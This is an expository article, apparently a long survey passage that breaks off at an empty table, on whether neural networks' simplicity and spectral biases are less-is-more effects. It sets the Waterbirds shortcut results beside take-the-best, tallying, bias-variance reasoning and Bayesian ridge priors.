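# Simplicity bias and spectral bias in neural networks, and whether they are a less-is-more effect

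## The question and the concepts it needs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to fit their data with simple functions, even when more complicated functions would fit equally well. Spectral bias is a narrower tendency of the same kind, in which a network fits the slowly varying parts of its target before the rapidly varying ones. Psychologists who study heuristics (rules of thumb for judging and choosing) have found cases where a rule that leaves out information predicts better than a method that uses all of it, which they call less-is-more effects. The two biases resemble these effects, and the question is whether they are less-is-more effects themselves.

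The Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), gives a concrete example of the question. A classifier has to sort pictures of birds into waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, and landbirds. The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background of open water or forest. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a classifier can get most of them right by using either the bird or the background.

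*SwordBench* (2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land in the training set. A rule that used only the background would therefore get 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures right, or 95%. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the same rule would get half of the pictures right.

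They then trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, in the ordinary way. It classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average, weighted to match the training mix, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A rule based only on the background would have scored zero on its worst combination, so the network had evidently learned something about birds but still relied on the background. Newer models have a similar problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 75.3% on average and 47.2% on the worst combination for a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, without further training on Waterbirds.

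Whether it is a mistake to rely on the background depends on the pictures the rule is used on. Suppose another rule uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time (an invented figure), whatever the background. If 95% of birds in future pictures still match their backgrounds, the background rule is more accurate, at 95%. If birds are equally likely to appear on either background, it is less accurate, at 50%. The two rules are equally accurate when 90% of birds match their backgrounds, and we can't tell from the rules alone whether future pictures will fall above or below that point. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue more generally that a strategy is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it, a principle they call ecological rationality.

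A picture's label is the correct answer attached to it. A feature is any property of the input that carries information about the label, so the background and the beak are both features. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change.

### Networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for a good setting of them. The network takes an input $x$ (here the pixels of a picture) and returns an output $f(x;w)$ (here a score for "waterbird"), where $w$ stands for the weights. Under one setting of the weights, the output depends mostly on large blue areas. Under another it depends on the shape of the bill, and under most settings it depends on nothing of interest.

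The search needs a measure of how wrong the network currently is, usually called the loss. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, used the mean squared error over the $N$ training examples:

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f(x_i;w)\big)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and works out, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. This list of sensitivities is the gradient, $\nabla E$. The procedure then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats:

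$$w(t+1) = w(t) - \epsilon\, \nabla E\big(w(t)\big)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\epsilon$ sets their size. In practice most people estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 pictures and went through the Waterbirds training set 300 times.

Each training step adjusts the network in the direction that reduces the error fastest, regardless of whether that means using the bird or the background. Because the background matches the bird 95% of the time, learning to use it immediately reduces the error a great deal. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the pictures, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 6.7%. We would expect this result if the network first learned to use the background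 and learned the exceptions later, although the pattern alone does not prove it.

### Overfitting

Low error on the training data is useful only as a means to low error on test data, meaning examples that played no part in setting the weights. Training error can be low while test error is high, because any finite sample contains accidental patterns as well as regularities, and a sufficiently flexible function can fit both. Overfitting means fitting the accidental patterns and predicting worse as a result.

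Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with the daily temperature in London in 2000. They fitted polynomials of different degrees to random samples of 30 observations. The degree of a polynomial is the highest power in it, and a higher degree allows the curve more bends. As the degree increased, the curve fitted the 30 observations more closely. But the error in predicting new observations fell only until degree 4 and then rose, so the curve that fitted the sample best was a poor choice for prediction.

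Limiting the number of weights is an unreliable way to make a neural network predict well, though people long recommended it. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes double descent, in which test error may fall a second time as weights are added to a network that already fits every training example. A network that large could represent many functions that fit the training data but predict badly. It often predicts well, and the reason must have something to do with which of the fitting functions it learns.

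### Inductive bias and priors

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* also tests a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background match in 100% of the training pictures. The background rule and a perfect bird rule give the same answer on every one of these pictures, so the labels can't be used to tell the rules apart. A network trained on this data will still rely on one rule, the other, or some mixture.

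A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. Simplicity bias is one kind, and every method needs some inductive bias because the training data don't determine the outputs for unseen inputs. Geman and colleagues went further and concluded that learning complex tasks is essentially impossible unless the designer builds in suitable biases beforehand.

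An inductive bias can be a hard restriction or a soft preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the difference with polynomials again. One could permit only straight lines, which is a restriction, and it fails badly if the truth is curved. Alternatively one could permit a very high degree but add a penalty to the loss, for example

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

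where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. The penalty grows with the power, so bends are expensive. If the points lie on a straight line, the cheapest perfect fit is that line. If they really do lie on a complicated curve, the improvement in fit can pay for the bends. Wilson's view is that large neural networks behave in roughly this way, although nobody writes the penalty into their loss.

Statisticians describe soft preferences of this kind with a prior, which is the weight given to each possible function before any data are seen. Wilson quotes an old result that shows what a prior can buy. Let $P(h)$ be the prior weight of a function $h$, let $\hat R(h)$ be the share of the $n$ training examples that $h$ gets wrong, and let $R(h)$ be the share it would get wrong in the long run. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

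$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

For the Waterbirds training set, with $n = 4{,}795$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the long-run error of a function with prior weight $2^{-100}$ exceeds its training error by at most 8.7 percentage points. For a function with prior weight $2^{-1000}$, the difference is at most 26.9 points. So functions with higher prior weight have better guarantees, provided they fit the training data.

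This inequality holds whether or not the prior favours simple functions. If the prior gave the highest weight to extremely complicated functions, the inequality would be of little use, because hardly any of those functions would fit real data. The case for a prior that favours simple functions therefore rests on the empirical claim that simple functions often fit real data.

The second condition is that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, since the long-run error $R(h)$ refers only to such examples. Waterbirds does not meet this condition. The background rule is about as simple as a rule for pictures can be, and its 5% error on the training pictures is a good guide to its error on new pictures with the same mix, but no guide to its error on the evenly divided test pictures. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used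 on is called a distribution shift, and *ExMap* (2024) describes the change from the Waterbirds training set to its test set as one.

The training mix also matters, and people can change it. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), changing the mix of birds and backgrounds in a randomly chosen training subset raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination from 52.3% to 63.7%.

### Bias, variance and noise

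Within a single, unchanging source of data there is an exact account of how a method that ignores something can predict better than one that does not. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source, training the same method on each, and comparing the functions that come out. For squared error, the expected error on a new example then splits into three parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

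Bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average of all those trained functions. It measures what the method gets systematically wrong, however lucky the sample. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual functions and their own average, so it measures how much the result depends on which examples happened to turn up. Noise is the spread that remains in the answer once the input is known. If two days with the same date have different temperatures, no function of the date can be right about both. (When one counts right and wrong answers instead of squaring errors, the parts combine in a less tidy way, but the same forces are at work.)

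An inductive bias is a preference among functions, whereas the bias in the formula is a systematic error. A strong preference produces a large systematic error only when it favors functions far from the true one.

Geman and colleagues describe two extreme ways to choose a curve. The first is to draw it through every observed point. At those points the curve has no bias, because it is right on average, but its variance is high because it follows all the noise in the sample. The second is to choose a curve in advance and ignore the data, which reduces the variance to zero but leaves whatever bias the chosen curve has. Useful methods lie in between, and the best compromise can include some bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with an artificial temperature curve, a polynomial of degree 3. With samples of 30 noisy observations, polynomials of degree 2 predicted better than polynomials of degree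 10, although only the degree 10 polynomials can reproduce the true curve.

A small calculation shows how the amount of data matters. Suppose method A ignores part of the input and has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, while method B uses all of the input and has a bias of 0 and a variance of 5. The noise is the same for both, so we can leave it out. Suppose also that variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, as it is for a simple average, while bias stays constant.

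| Amount of data | Error of method A | Error of method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 5 = 5 | A |
| Three times as much | 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | Neither |
| Ten times as much | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | B |

With the original sample, A does better because it leaves something out. This advantage doesn't come from saving time or effort, since B would still do worse with unlimited computation. With ten times the data, B does better, and most of A's error now comes from its bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same point about real methods, whose learning curves can cross as the sample grows, so which method is better can depend on the sample size.

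Wilson calls the term "trade-off" a misnomer because a flexible method with a well-chosen soft preference can have little bias and little variance. The table therefore does not establish that less bias always means more variance. The calculation also does not cover distribution shift, because it averages over training sets and new examples from one source, and in Waterbirds the source changes.

### Two candidate answers

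One answer is that networks' preference for simple functions is a useful simplification. On this view, a network that ignores some of the available features accepts a little bias and avoids a larger amount of variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple heuristics in a similar way. These heuristics include take-the-best, which chooses between two options using the most valid cue that distinguishes them, and tallying, which counts cues without weighting them. Wilson, writing about networks, likewise considers a flexible method with a preference for simple solutions a good general approach to prediction.

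The rival answer is that the preference leads to fragile shortcuts. The network relies on the feature that is easiest to use instead of a better one in the data, and fails when the easy feature stops matching the label. Sagawa and colleagues call such correlations "misleading heuristics", which is close to the opposite of what Gigerenzer and Brighton mean by "heuristics".

The two answers may be compatible. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) calls the preference for simplicity a "double-edged sword" because it can lead a network to rely on a simple shortcut, such as an image's background, but can also keep it from relying on complicated features that are just as unreliable.

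## How simple heuristics can beat methods that use more information

### The less-is-more effect

Companies often want to know which past customers will buy from them again. Experienced managers tend to use a hiatus rule, which classes a customer as inactive after, say, nine months without a purchase. The Pareto/NBD statistical model uses that information and more to estimate how often customers buy and how fast they drop out. Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) fitted the model to 40 weeks of transactions and tested both methods on the next 40 weeks. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, reports that the hiatus rule correctly classified 83% of clothing customers, compared with 75% for the model, and 77% of airline customers, compared with 74%. Both methods correctly classified 77% of music customers.

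The usual argument for simple heuristics is that they save effort. In this accuracy-effort trade-off, people accept somewhat worse answers because gathering and combining more information takes time. Gigerenzer and Brighton define a less-is-more effect as a case in which more information or computation lowers accuracy, so switching to the richer method wouldn't help even if it took no extra effort. They claim that there is typically a point past which more information or computation makes predictions worse, not that accuracy keeps rising as information is removed. By using less information, they mean ignoring cues, the weights of cues, or the dependencies between cues.

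Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, defines the effect formally. A less-is-more effect occurs when strategy P uses only part of the information that strategy T uses but predicts more accurately. Because the definition compares only P and T, the effect can be real even if a third strategy would beat both by using all the information better than T does. Much of the later dispute is about whether such a strategy exists.

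### Take-the-best and tallying

Both rules apply to choices between two options, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants or which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. The quantity in question is the criterion. Each option either has or lacks a number of cues, such as a football team in the top league. A cue discriminates when one option has it and the other doesn't, and its validity is the share of such cases in which it points to the right option:

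$$v = \frac{C}{C+W}$$

where $C$ counts the correct inferences and $W$ the wrong ones in the comparisons seen so far. Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed take-the-best in 1996 as a model of how people make these judgements from memory. It has three parts:

1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that discriminates between the two options.
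3. Decision rule: choose the option that this cue favours.

Tallying has no search order. One counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more.

*Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2022) illustrates the two rules with a choice between a rural and an urban home. The track records below are invented to show where the validities come from.

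| Cue | Home it favours | Right and wrong so far | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to museums | Urban | 40 and 10 | 0.80 |
| Low price | Rural | 35 and 15 | 0.70 |
| Low pollution | Rural | 30 and 20 | 0.60 |

Take-the-best compares the homes' closeness to museums first, finds a difference, and picks the urban home without using price or pollution. If both homes were close to museums, it would compare prices next and pick the rural home. Tallying picks the rural home in both cases, by two cues to one in the first.

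A linear model gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights, so its answer depends on their values. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the museum cue outweighs the other two together, and the model gives the same answer as take-the-best. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the other two together outweigh the museum cue, and the model gives the same answer as tallying.

### Twenty data sets

Multiple linear regression, the standard way to find such weights, fits the weighted sum to the known cases as closely as possible. This accounts for overlap between cues. If price and pollution usually go together, for example, regression does not treat them as two independent reasons.

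Dawes and other researchers found in the 1970s that equal weights, a method called tallying, could predict almost as well as regression weights, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that distinguished members of Dawes's audiences told him this was impossible. The early comparisons were flawed because the researchers cross-validated regression, fitting it to one half of the data and testing it on the other, but did not do the same for tallying.

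Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) cross-validated every method on 20 data sets in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, so that no method was tested on the data used to fit it. The tasks came from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, and ten of the data sets came from a regression textbook. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, given cues such as writing scores.

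| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 68% |

Regression did better than tallying on the data used for fitting but worse on new comparisons, as one would expect from overfitting.

The margin of three percentage points is small, but it surprised people because they expected take-the-best to lose. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists predicted that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and none predicted that it would do better. However, researchers who use these data sets usually reduce each cue to two values by splitting it at the median, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe. This removes finer differences, such as those between two writing scores, which might have helped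 regression more than take-the-best.

### The test against a neural network

Regression is itself fairly simple, so a more flexible method might have done better. Chater, Oaksford, Nakisa and Redington (2003) tested several on the task of judging which of two cities is larger: a three-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to stored ones, and C4.5, which builds decision trees.

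The four methods performed about equally well. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, but the flexible methods did better with larger samples. This seemed to fit the familiar pattern of simple rules working better when data is scarce and flexible methods when it is plentiful.

In a 2006 reanalysis, Brighton found that Chater and colleagues had trained each method on some of the cities and then tested it on all of them, including those it had trained on. This favours methods that memorize, especially when the training sample is large. Suppose one method remembers every comparison between two training cities but is right only 65% of the time on other comparisons, while a simple rule is right 75% of the time on both kinds. With enough training cities, the first method scores higher on the full test, even though it is worse at new comparisons.

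| Share of cities in the training sample | Share of all pairs already seen | Measured accuracy of the memorizing method | Measured accuracy of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 71% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 87% | 75% |

The memorizing method overtakes the simple rule in the measurements although it is ten points worse on every new comparison.

When Brighton tested the methods only on new comparisons, take-the-best predicted better than all the other methods at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that he repeated the analysis on 20 data sets and found the same pattern in most of them. Their published curves for the city task cover a nearest-neighbour method, two tree-building programs and a linear perceptron, which is a network without a middle layer that they describe as essentially logistic regression. The curves are therefore weaker evidence about multilayer networks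 than about the other methods, although Gigerenzer and Brighton also write that neural, similarity-based and tree methods tend to perform alike on such tasks. The networks were also small and had few examples, so the tests leave open whether the result carries over to deep networks.

### Why ignoring dependencies can help

Nearly every flexible method can reproduce any pattern of answers that take-the-best can give. Take-the-best therefore can't outperform these methods by having less bias, so if it outperforms them, it must have lower variance.

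Gigerenzer and Brighton trace the lower variance to one feature of take-the-best, the order in which it searches the cues. It ranks each cue by its validity over all comparisons, ignoring the other cues. A greedy version ranks the cues by conditional validity instead. It picks the best cue, sets aside the comparisons that cue has decided, recomputes the validity of the remaining cues on the rest, and repeats. Tree-building programs work in a similar way. The greedy version accounts for how the cues depend on one another, and Schmitt and Martignon (2006) proved that it fits known data better than the original.

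On new cities, the greedy version was less accurate, falling to about the level of the more complicated methods. Both versions stop at the first discriminating cue and ignore the rest, so the number of cues used in a decision can't explain the difference. The versions differ only in that the greedy one tries to learn the dependencies between cues, and it did worse because it had to learn them from a small sample.

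The cues in the city data did depend on one another, with correlations ranging from −0.25 to 0.54. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that take-the-best succeeds even though the world is not as simple as the rule. The rule ignores the dependencies between cues, which a small sample is not enough to learn.

### Environments that favour each rule

If this account is right, the greedy version should do better wherever the dependencies are easy to learn. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments to compare the two versions, and each version did better in one of them.

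In the binary environment, the cues are the digits of the criterion written in base two. With three cues, there are eight objects, with values from 0 to 7. Object 3 has the cues 0, 1, 1 and object 4 has the cues 1, 0, 0. The leading digit matters most, so take-the-best with the right cue order ranks every pair correctly, including object 4 above object 3. Tallying wrongly ranks object 3 above object 4, because object 3 has two positive cues and object 4 has one.

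But the cue order has to be estimated from a sample, and here the greedy version predicted better than take-the-best. Over all pairs of the eight objects, the three cues have validities of 1, 0.75 and 0.625, so a small sample can easily put the second and third in the wrong order. Among pairs that the first cue leaves tied, the second cue is always right and the third is right 75% of the time. The greedy version compares the two cues on these pairs, where the gap is wider, so it is probably less likely to misorder them.

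The Guttman environment is nearly the opposite. Each object has all the positive cues of the object below it and one more. A cue that discriminates between two objects is always right, so its validity is 1 and the cues can be searched in any order. The cues are also highly correlated. Take-the-best predicted better than its greedy version here, probably because the first few cues decide most of the sampled comparisons, which leaves the greedy version very little data for evaluating the others. Take-the-best evaluates every cue on the whole sample.

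In both environments, take-the-best had no bias, and variance explained almost all of the difference in error. So a rule can have exactly the right form for its environment and still predict less accurately than one that is easier to learn from the available data.

This qualifies some well-known results about when take-the-best is a good choice. Gigerenzer lists three conditions under which take-the-best and a linear model with the same cue order give the same answer. The first is that the weights are noncompensatory, meaning that each weight is larger than all the later weights together:

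$$w_i > \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} w_j$$

The weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in the example of the two homes satisfy this condition, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 do not. Another condition is dominance, where one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. The last is cumulative dominance, a looser form that compares running totals of the cues instead of single cues. In all three cases, take-the-best makes the same choice as the linear model and so has the same bias.

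These cases are common. Şimşek (2013) examined 51 natural data sets and found that in half of them, at least 90% of comparisons met one of the conditions. When cues were split at the median, the 90% figure rose to 97%. Gigerenzer concludes that people ought to use take-the-best rather than linear models where the conditions hold. That is reasonable if the heuristic also has lower variance, which the conditions don't guarantee. The binary environment is noncompensatory, and take-the-best still lost there, though to its greedy version, not a linear model. The high percentages also explain why the average differences between methods are so small, since two methods that agree on nine comparisons out of ten can differ in accuracy only on the tenth.

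Tallying, by contrast, suits environments in which the cues are about equally good, because equal weights are then nearly correct. According to Einhorn and Hogarth (1975), it does well when a linear model can explain at most half of the variance in the criterion, when there are ten or fewer objects per cue, and when the cues are correlated. A noisy criterion and little data per cue both make regression weights unreliable. The role of correlation is less clear. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite this result, but elsewhere in the same article they list low redundancy between cues as a condition for tallying, based on later work by Hogarth and Karelaia.

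### The objection that ignoring information is never best

Regression without a prior is a weak benchmark for heuristics when data are scarce, because it relies entirely on the sample. Statisticians have known for decades how to make its estimates less sensitive to the sample. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argue that heuristics win only against methods that use the data badly, and that a method combining all the data with a suitable prior would beat both.

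Their argument starts from ridge regression, a standard cautious form of regression. Code each cue in a comparison as $+1$ if it favours the left option, $-1$ if it favours the right option and $0$ if there is no difference. Code the correct answer $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$ in the same way. Let $X$ be the table of cue values, with one row per comparison, and $w$ the list of weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

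$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \theta \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term is a penalty on large weights, and $\theta$ sets its strength. With $\theta = 0$ this is ordinary regression.

The penalty has the same effect as a prior under which each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\eta^2$. The penalty's strength is $\theta = \sigma^2/\eta^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in $y$. A narrow bell curve is a strong prior, because it takes a lot of data to move a weight far from zero.

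Parpart and colleagues add one assumption, that the sign of every cue is known in advance. Being higher in the league, for instance, can make a football team more likely to win but not less. If we code all the cues so that their signs are positive, the prior keeps only the positive half of each bell curve. They call this the half-ridge model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights after seeing the data is proportional to

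$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\eta^2}\right), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Now let the prior become stronger without limit, so that $\eta$ goes to zero. All the weights shrink towards zero, but a choice between two options depends only on their relative sizes. So we can measure them in units of $\eta$, writing $u = w/\eta$:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y - \eta Xu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2}\right), \qquad u_j \ge 0$$

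As $\eta$ goes to zero, the term $\eta Xu$ disappears and the left-hand factor becomes a constant, so the data no longer affect the result. The result is then the same half bell curve for every cue, with a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Every cue therefore has the same weight, which makes the weighted sum equivalent to tallying.

In an invented example of the approach to this limit, two uncorrelated cues each discriminate in 20 comparisons, $\sigma^2 = 1$, and ordinary regression gives the cues weights of 0.6 and 0.2.

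| Width of the prior ($\eta$) | Average weight of the stronger cue | Average weight of the weaker cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.086 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0084 | 0.0081 | 1.04 |

With the widest prior, the stronger cue would outweigh two cues like the weaker one. It would no longer do so at a width of 0.1, and at 0.01 the model is nearly just counting cues. If the signs were unknown, the prior would be the whole bell curve, and the mean of every rescaled weight would approach zero as the prior narrowed. Tallying's accuracy here therefore comes entirely from knowing the signs.

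Take-the-best needs another model, because it uses the validities that tallying ignores. Parpart and colleagues make one copy of the answer for each cue and use all the cues to predict every copy. The prior penalizes only the weights from a cue to another cue's copy. Without a penalty, every copy has the ordinary regression solution. With an infinitely strong penalty, each cue predicts only its own copy, and its weight depends only on its validity. Choosing the answer by the sign of the prediction with the largest absolute value then means following the most valid cue that discriminates, which is exactly take-the-best. Counting the signs of the predictions instead gives a version of tallying that learns the signs from the data.

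Heuristics could still predict best despite this equivalence, if an extreme prior were the best one. To test this, Parpart and colleagues ran their models on the 20 data sets of Czerlinski and colleagues with priors of many different strengths. Intermediate priors predicted best in all 20. For the half-ridge model, this was true at every training sample size. Models with intermediate priors use all the information, but they give the data less influence than ordinary regression does.

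In the half-ridge simulations, ordinary regression with known cue directions also predicted better than tallying, the reverse of the 1999 result. Parpart and colleagues say this happened because regression could no longer get a cue's direction wrong. When the methods had to learn the directions from the training data, less-is-more effects reappeared. A good part of tallying's advantage over regression thus seems to come from avoiding wrong directions, which are especially damaging because they turn evidence for an option into evidence against it.

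The amount of data also mattered. On a house-price task, take-the-best beat ordinary regression when there were 20 training cases but lost when there were 100. This fits the variance explanation, but it suggests that take-the-best does not generally lead at every sample size, as it did in Brighton's reanalysis of the city task.

Gigerenzer and Brighton deny that take-the-best works because the world resembles it, while Parpart and colleagues think heuristics work because they amount to strong priors that roughly match the environment. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Cues in the city data depend on one another, but ignoring this reduces accuracy only slightly, so a prior that assumes no dependence is wrong in detail but close enough to be useful when there is little data to correct it.

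### Replies on behalf of heuristics

Brighton replies that rewriting a heuristic as a Bayesian model does not settle the matter, because such a model makes the best use of all data only if it describes the environment correctly. In many real problems, nobody knows the relevant probabilities, and stable probabilities may not exist.

One of Brighton's examples concerns a burglar in Baltimore County who committed 15 burglaries while living in one home. The task is to find the home from the locations of the crimes. One method takes their average location. Another builds a map of probabilities, assuming that offenders are less likely to strike farther from home. Given all 15 locations, the map was almost exactly right and the average was about 1.5 kilometres off. But when Brighton repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 15, the average was more accurate for samples of fewer than nine crimes.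 The average isn't optimal, and nobody could say what would be, but it predicts better than the map under those conditions. Brighton thinks claims about rationality should be comparative in this way.

This answers the general claim that discarding information is never optimal well, because that claim depends on having the right model. It answers the simulations much less well, since they used real data, tested the models on new comparisons, and did not assume that anyone knew the true probabilities. On these 20 data sets, a half-ridge model with an intermediate prior is more ecologically rational than tallying by Brighton's own comparative standard.

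Defenders of heuristics have a better argument, which is that the intermediate prior is hard to find when data are scarce. The simulations show how accurate each prior strength was, but someone facing a new problem has to choose a strength before knowing this. The normal method is to set aside part of the data and see which strength predicts it best, but with 20 cases there is little to set aside. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2018 article, acknowledge a similar difficulty in deciding which heuristic to use when data are scarce.

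Their own proposal gives heuristics a more favourable role. Ridge regression pulls all weights towards zero, which amounts to assuming that no cue is of any use. They pull the weights towards those of a heuristic instead:

$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \theta \lVert w - w_{\text{prior}}\rVert^2$$

For tallying, the weights in $w_{\text{prior}}$ are all the same size. For take-the-best, they double with each step up in validity (1, 2, 4), so each is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. The researchers trained these models on 50 comparisons from each of the 20 data sets and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. When the penalty was too strong, the accuracy of ordinary ridge regression fell towards chance, while that of the new models fell only to the accuracy of the heuristic. A prior made by shuffling regression weights among the cues did not prevent the drop towards chance,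 so the benefit came from the heuristics and not simply from having a nonzero prior. These results suggest that a heuristic is a good starting point when it is unclear how far to trust the data, but that letting the data adjust it is better than keeping it fixed.

One could also defend heuristics by arguing that people can't carry out the intermediate calculations. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain can. If it can't, people may do well to use take-the-best, but the reason would be that it saves effort, which is the accuracy-effort trade-off that Gigerenzer and Brighton set out to replace.

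## What it means for a learned function to be simple

Take-the-best is clearly simple, because one can count the cues it looks up. The simplicity of a trained network's function is harder to measure, because a network with millions of weights may still compute a rule as simple as "mostly blue means waterbird". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) complained that researchers explained the success of networks by a preference for simple models but left the word "simple" vague. The word can be defined exactly in at least half a dozen ways, which sometimes give opposite answers.

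### Boundaries, frequencies and directions

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. Two classes are linearly separable if one straight cut divides them. Shah and colleagues extend this idea to features that need several cuts, measuring a feature's complexity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows.

They built artificial features to fit this definition. In a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate over five intervals, so separating them takes four cuts. Either feature can predict the label perfectly, so they differ only in simplicity. The measure is exact for such data, but Paren (2026) points out in *Sometimes less is more* that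 it is hard to apply to other data. For example, nobody knows how many linear pieces it takes to separate images of waterbirds from images of landbirds by their pixels.

Frequency describes how rapidly a function's output rises and falls as the input changes. Mathematicians can write a function as a sum of waves, and a smooth function consists mostly of slow ones. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compute a network's output on a regular grid of inputs, split the result into waves, and take the average frequency:

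$$C_{\text{Fourier}} = \frac{\sum_k k\, a_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

where $a_k$ is the size of the wave with frequency $k$. A function with $a_1 = 0.9$ and $a_{20} = 0.1$ has a complexity of 2.9. If the two waves are equally large, it is 10.5. Teney and colleagues also use polynomials of increasing degree in place of waves. Their grids have only two input dimensions in the main comparisons, since the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

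A function can also be simple because it depends on few directions in the input space, where a direction is a weighted sum of the inputs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) test whether a network depends only on a chosen set of directions by mixing two examples. They keep the first example's values along those directions and take everything else from the second. If the network still gives the first example's answer, it uses only those directions. They also require that a new model trained only on the rest of the input classifies well, because the rest might otherwise be only noise.

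In the Waterbirds experiment, a small network learned from 2,048 features that a pretrained ResNet-50 had extracted from the pictures. Three directions among those features were nearly enough, with accuracy of 91.9% on the original examples and 91.5% on the mixed ones. However, a rule that uses three directions among the extracted features could still be very complicated as a function of the pixels.

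### Description length and sensitivity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. No general procedure can find this length, so researchers estimate it with a compression program. They usually study Boolean functions, which take a string of $n$ bits and return one bit. A Boolean function's truth table lists its outputs for all $2^n$ inputs in order, and the more the table compresses, the simpler the function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies this measure to a network with seven binary inputs, whose truth table has 128 entries. When the researchers drew the weights at random, the functions that appeared most often all had highly compressible tables.

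Sensitivity is the probability that the answer changes when one flips a randomly chosen bit of a random input. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, write it as

$$\mathcal{S}(f) = \Pr_{x,\,i}\big[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big]$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For long strings they estimate it from a sample of 10,000. They also adapt the idea to text by replacing one word of a review at random and checking whether a network changes its verdict on the reviewer's mood. This makes sensitivity one of the few measures that carry over easily to real data.

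The table below compares four functions of four bits. Parity is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when even. The last function is an arbitrary table, like one made by tossing a coin for each entry. We can measure compressibility with a version of the Lempel-Ziv method, which cuts the truth table into pieces. Each piece ends when it no longer matches any stretch that began earlier in the table, and fewer pieces mean better compression.

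| Function | Truth table | Pieces | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
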